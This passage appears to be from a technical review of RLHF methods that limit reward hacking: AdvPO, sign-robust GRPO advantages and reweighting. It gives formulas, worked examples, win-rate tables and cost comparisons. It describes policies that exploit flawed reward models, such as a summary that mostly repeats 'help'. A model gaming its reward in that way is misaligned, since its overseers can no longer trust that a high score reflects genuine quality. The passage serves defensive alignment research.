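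AdvPO is less cautious than methods that penalise each answer separately, because it uses one set of weights for all answers. Suppose half of the policy's answers have more emojis than the references and half have fewer, by the same amount. A separate penalty on each answer would lower every score. But a wrong weight for emojis can't make both groups' scores too high at once, so AdvPO subtracts nothing.

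The proof behind the confidence region assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, the researchers chose the region's size from four values by watching the reward and the uncertainty during training, so the probability that the true reward lies inside it is unknown.

In a test with 7-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter reference, the uncertainty grew as the gap between the proxy and reference rewards widened. Three 3-billion-parameter models, similar in total size, tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five did not help. The researchers also trained models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

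| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0% | 30.5% | 77% | 20% |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 65.5% | 19.0% | 84% | 16% |

The reference answers explain much of the large gain on summaries. When PPO used the same references, AdvPO led by 55 to 39 on 100 prompts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers' method of choosing the final policies also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, they took the version with the highest proxy reward, which reward hacking can inflate, while for AdvPO they also avoided versions whose uncertainty kept rising.

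The three-model ensemble needed about as much memory as AdvPO, but each of its members was less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model. The result therefore favours one large model over three small ones, but it does not show how AdvPO compares with an ensemble of full-sized models.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble. It trains the model to give calibrated uncertainty estimates and uses these estimates to stabilise the policy's updates.

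### Would a small change to the reward model reverse the update?

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that does not use the preference data. It builds on GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. An answer's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often starts when an advantage has the wrong sign, so the update reinforces a bad answer.

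They therefore calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the sign. If v is the answer's representation minus the group's average representation, moving the weights by a distance δ changes the advantage by at most δ‖v‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖v‖.

The method then replaces each advantage with the worst value it could take if the weights moved by up to ε:

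adjusted advantage = A · (1 − ε/Δ).

If Δ is large, the update stays almost the same. If Δ is smaller than ε, the update reverses direction.

One of their illustrations uses a reward model with six features. Three are sound, and the model correctly gives each a weight of 1.0. The other three are misleading, and the model gives each a weight of 0.4 instead of the correct −0.1. The table shows the method applied to some simple answers with ε = 1, with features measured relative to the group's average.

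| Answer | A | ‖v‖ | Δ | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of each sound feature | 3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| Five units of each misleading feature | 6 | 8.66 | 0.69 | −2.66 |
| The same misleading answer, if the model gave those features a weight of 1.0 | 15 | 8.66 | 1.73 | 6.34 |

Ordinary training would reinforce the misleading answer, whose true value is −1.5, twice as strongly as the sound one. With the adjustment, training discourages the misleading answer instead, because its high score comes from a large change in the representation that the model rewards only weakly. In the last row, the model rewards the same features strongly, and the method no longer detects the error. Δ measures how closely an answer's difference from the group aligns with what the reward model rewards, whether or not that reward is correct.

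The method sets ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the answers falls below it. In the best setting for Pythia 1B, it reversed the update for the 40 per cent of answers below ε. An answer that scores slightly below average can therefore become more probable.

The next table gives win rates against reference answers from the datasets, as judged by the model that also labelled the training data.

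| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO | Three-model ensemble | AdvPO | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
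| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

Sign robustness did best in five of the six rows. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it did no better than ordinary training. BSPO, which keeps the policy close to answers the original policy would plausibly give, reached 78.3 per cent there.

The biggest gain was with Pythia 1B, and it came mostly from preventing a late collapse. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8 per cent and then fell to 21.0, while sign robustness peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. Stopping each run at its peak would have reduced the gap from 39 points to about 6, but a developer without a reference model would struggle to tell when to stop.

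With Pythia 1B, the ensemble's policy surprisingly ended up worse than before reinforcement learning, and using three full-sized reward models instead of smaller ones made no difference (5.9 per cent). One of its summaries mostly repeated the word "help", a kind of failure that Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles had prevented. The training labels also came directly from the reference model, without the random errors that ensembles are best at averaging out. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against ensembles in general.

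Most of the benefit seems to come from distrusting answers that score close to the group's average. A simpler version that ignores ‖v‖ and uses only the size of the advantage reached 54.3 per cent with Pythia 1B. In separate tests that added random noise to the whole reward model, answers with a larger Δ kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.72), which supports Δ as a measure of how fragile a sign is.

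The method is sensitive to its settings. With Pythia 1B, the win rate ranged from 20 to 60 per cent depending on the share of answers below ε, and the researchers chose this share using the reference model's results on the evaluation prompts. When the reward model was trained on 2.3 million pairs instead of 116,000, the best setting reached a win rate of only 56.1 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for ordinary training. The policy still needed a KL penalty, because the reference reward collapsed when the penalty was very small.

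### Requirements and blind spots

The added time for reweighting comes from Ackermann and colleagues' runs with Pythia 1B (653 minutes with it, 549 without). The other two times come from Ono and colleagues' runs with a policy of the same size.

| Method | Old preference data | New labels | Added training time | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh labels | Useful, but not essential | Every round | New answers, labels and a new reward model each round | Biases in the labels |
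| Reweighting | All pairs, and each answer's probability under the policy that wrote it | None | 19% | Biases in the labels; behaviour that no old pair contains |
| AdvPO | The representation of every answer | None | 45% per step | Wrong weights on familiar features; faults in the representation |
| Sign robustness | None | None | Almost none | Wrong weights on strongly rewarded features; faults in the representation |

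All of these methods could miss a preference for long answers that annotators share. Fresh or reweighted labels would still contain it. AdvPO would treat length as familiar, so if length replaced detail in the earlier example, ten extra units would add 10 points of reward but only 1 point of uncertainty. Sign robustness would rate the preference as more reliable the more strongly the reward model had learned it.

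Reweighting and sign robustness act at different stages of training, so a developer can use both. Ono and colleagues tested the combination on summaries with Pythia 1B. Ordinary GRPO won 21.0 per cent of comparisons, GRPO with reweighting 57.6, sign robustness alone 60.0 and the two together 62.3. The combined result comes from one seed, and sign robustness alone varied by 2 points between seeds, so the 2.3-point gain from adding reweighting may be due to chance.

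None of the papers on these three methods tests its method with an ensemble. Ackermann and colleagues suggest combining ensembles with reweighting but did not try it. The closest experiment is Wolf and colleagues' ensemble of reward models from successive rounds, which relied on fresh labels. AdvPO and sign robustness both take a single network's representation as given, so the best complement to either might be an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately and would therefore represent answers differently.
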